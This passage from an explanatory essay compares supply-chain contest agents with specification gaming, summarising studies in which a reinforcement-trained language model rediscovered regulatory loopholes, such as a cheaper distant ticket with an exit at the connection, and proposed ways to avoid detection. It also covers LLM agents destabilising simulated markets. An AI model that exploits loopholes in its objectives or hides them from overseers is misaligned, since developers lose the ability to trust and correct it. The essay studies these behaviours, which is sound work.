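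A bad rating hurts only a seller that wants to keep selling, as the reputation rule of 2003 hurt only an agent that still had parts to buy. The deposit penalizes the seller in the same sale, so it works even in the last round. When the researchers asked sellers in the version without deposits about their plans, all of them intended to exploit the known end of the game.

These stated plans probably overstate what the sellers did, because the number of low-quality products stayed at about 10 to 13 a round after the first round, with no surge at the end. The amount of cheating also depended heavily on the set-up. In further runs, where sellers could exchange messages and came under financial pressure, they made only 7 to 10 counterfeit sales per run without deposits. When the pressure came from a price war, deposits made little difference to the number of counterfeit sales.

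In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would find loopholes in a much wider range of rules. They wrote 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations that authorities or companies had later amended to close loopholes. They removed the amendments and trained a fairly small language model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. The model proposed plans, and a second model simulated the results and scored them. Nobody told the first model to look for loopholes. Whenever it found one, the researchers' system added a rule against it and training continued.

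The trained model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed. For example, in a simulation of airline fares where it earned points for reaching a destination cheaply, the model proposed buying a ticket to a more distant city and getting off at the connection. It also proposed ways to avoid detection.

Training was not the main source of this ability, since the same model without training found 54% of the loopholes given the same number of attempts. It may have read about some of them, because they are public knowledge. Such reading can't explain everything, though. In 20 invented worlds with planted loopholes, the trained model still found 52% and the untrained one 61%. The scores came from another language model's simulation, so Liu and colleagues treat the results as evidence that the behaviour can arise, not as a measure of real-world harm.

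Two of their results resemble the history of the supply chain game. Multiplying the penalties in the rules by up to 20 delayed the first exploit but left the share of loopholes found about the same. Similarly, in the storage-charge simulations, higher charges reduced day-0 orders without ending the rush. In longer training runs, the model also kept finding new loopholes, because many of the added rules banned a particular plan without removing the reason for it. The storage charge had the same weakness because it left the low day-0 price in place.

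However, language models can destabilise a supply chain without trying to exploit a shortage. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), three models ran companies in a simulated supply chain disrupted by a fire. The retailers' orders varied 7 to 25 times as much as customer demand, compared with 6 to 7 times under a standard restocking formula, so the bullwhip effect was often stronger than usual. But the agents rarely broke rules, and when they did, it was mostly by placing orders they could not pay for. A screen for hoarding flagged five messages, all of them harmless.

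### Where the comparison fails

TacTex and Deep Maize did what their programmers wanted, and any conflict was between the programmers and the organisers. The most important difference from specification gaming is that there the system does something its own developers or users did not want. An organiser could deal with the programmers' behaviour by changing the rules of the contest. In specification gaming, the developers also have to find out what their system is doing. A team that had typed in the order sizes itself already knew this.

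TacTex's 2005 version falls in between. It chose its own day-0 orders using data from earlier games, but its designers had built it to look for times when components were cheap and would have been pleased that it found one.

The entrants had also agreed to compete. The organisers wanted strategic play and invited teams to win under published rules, so a team that looked for a clever way to make money was doing part of what the organisers had asked. Someone who asks an AI system to record a day's sales has not invited it to look for weaknesses in the quota system. The 2003 agents are therefore easier to defend than a model that invents a sale, even though both produced a high score that the designer did not want.

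Most tests of specification gaming involve a single system with a flawed objective. The losses of 2003 came from several agents at once, each with a sensible objective, and buying early could work well for an agent if no others did it. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) studies a situation closer to this. Its simulated firms, run by language models, undercut one another until the market collapsed, and larger models were no better at avoiding this than smaller ones. The paper also describes a small model trained to keep the market stable and profitable, which outperformed every other model tried. But that model was trained against opponents that did not change, and it has not been tested in a market where the other firms keep adapting.
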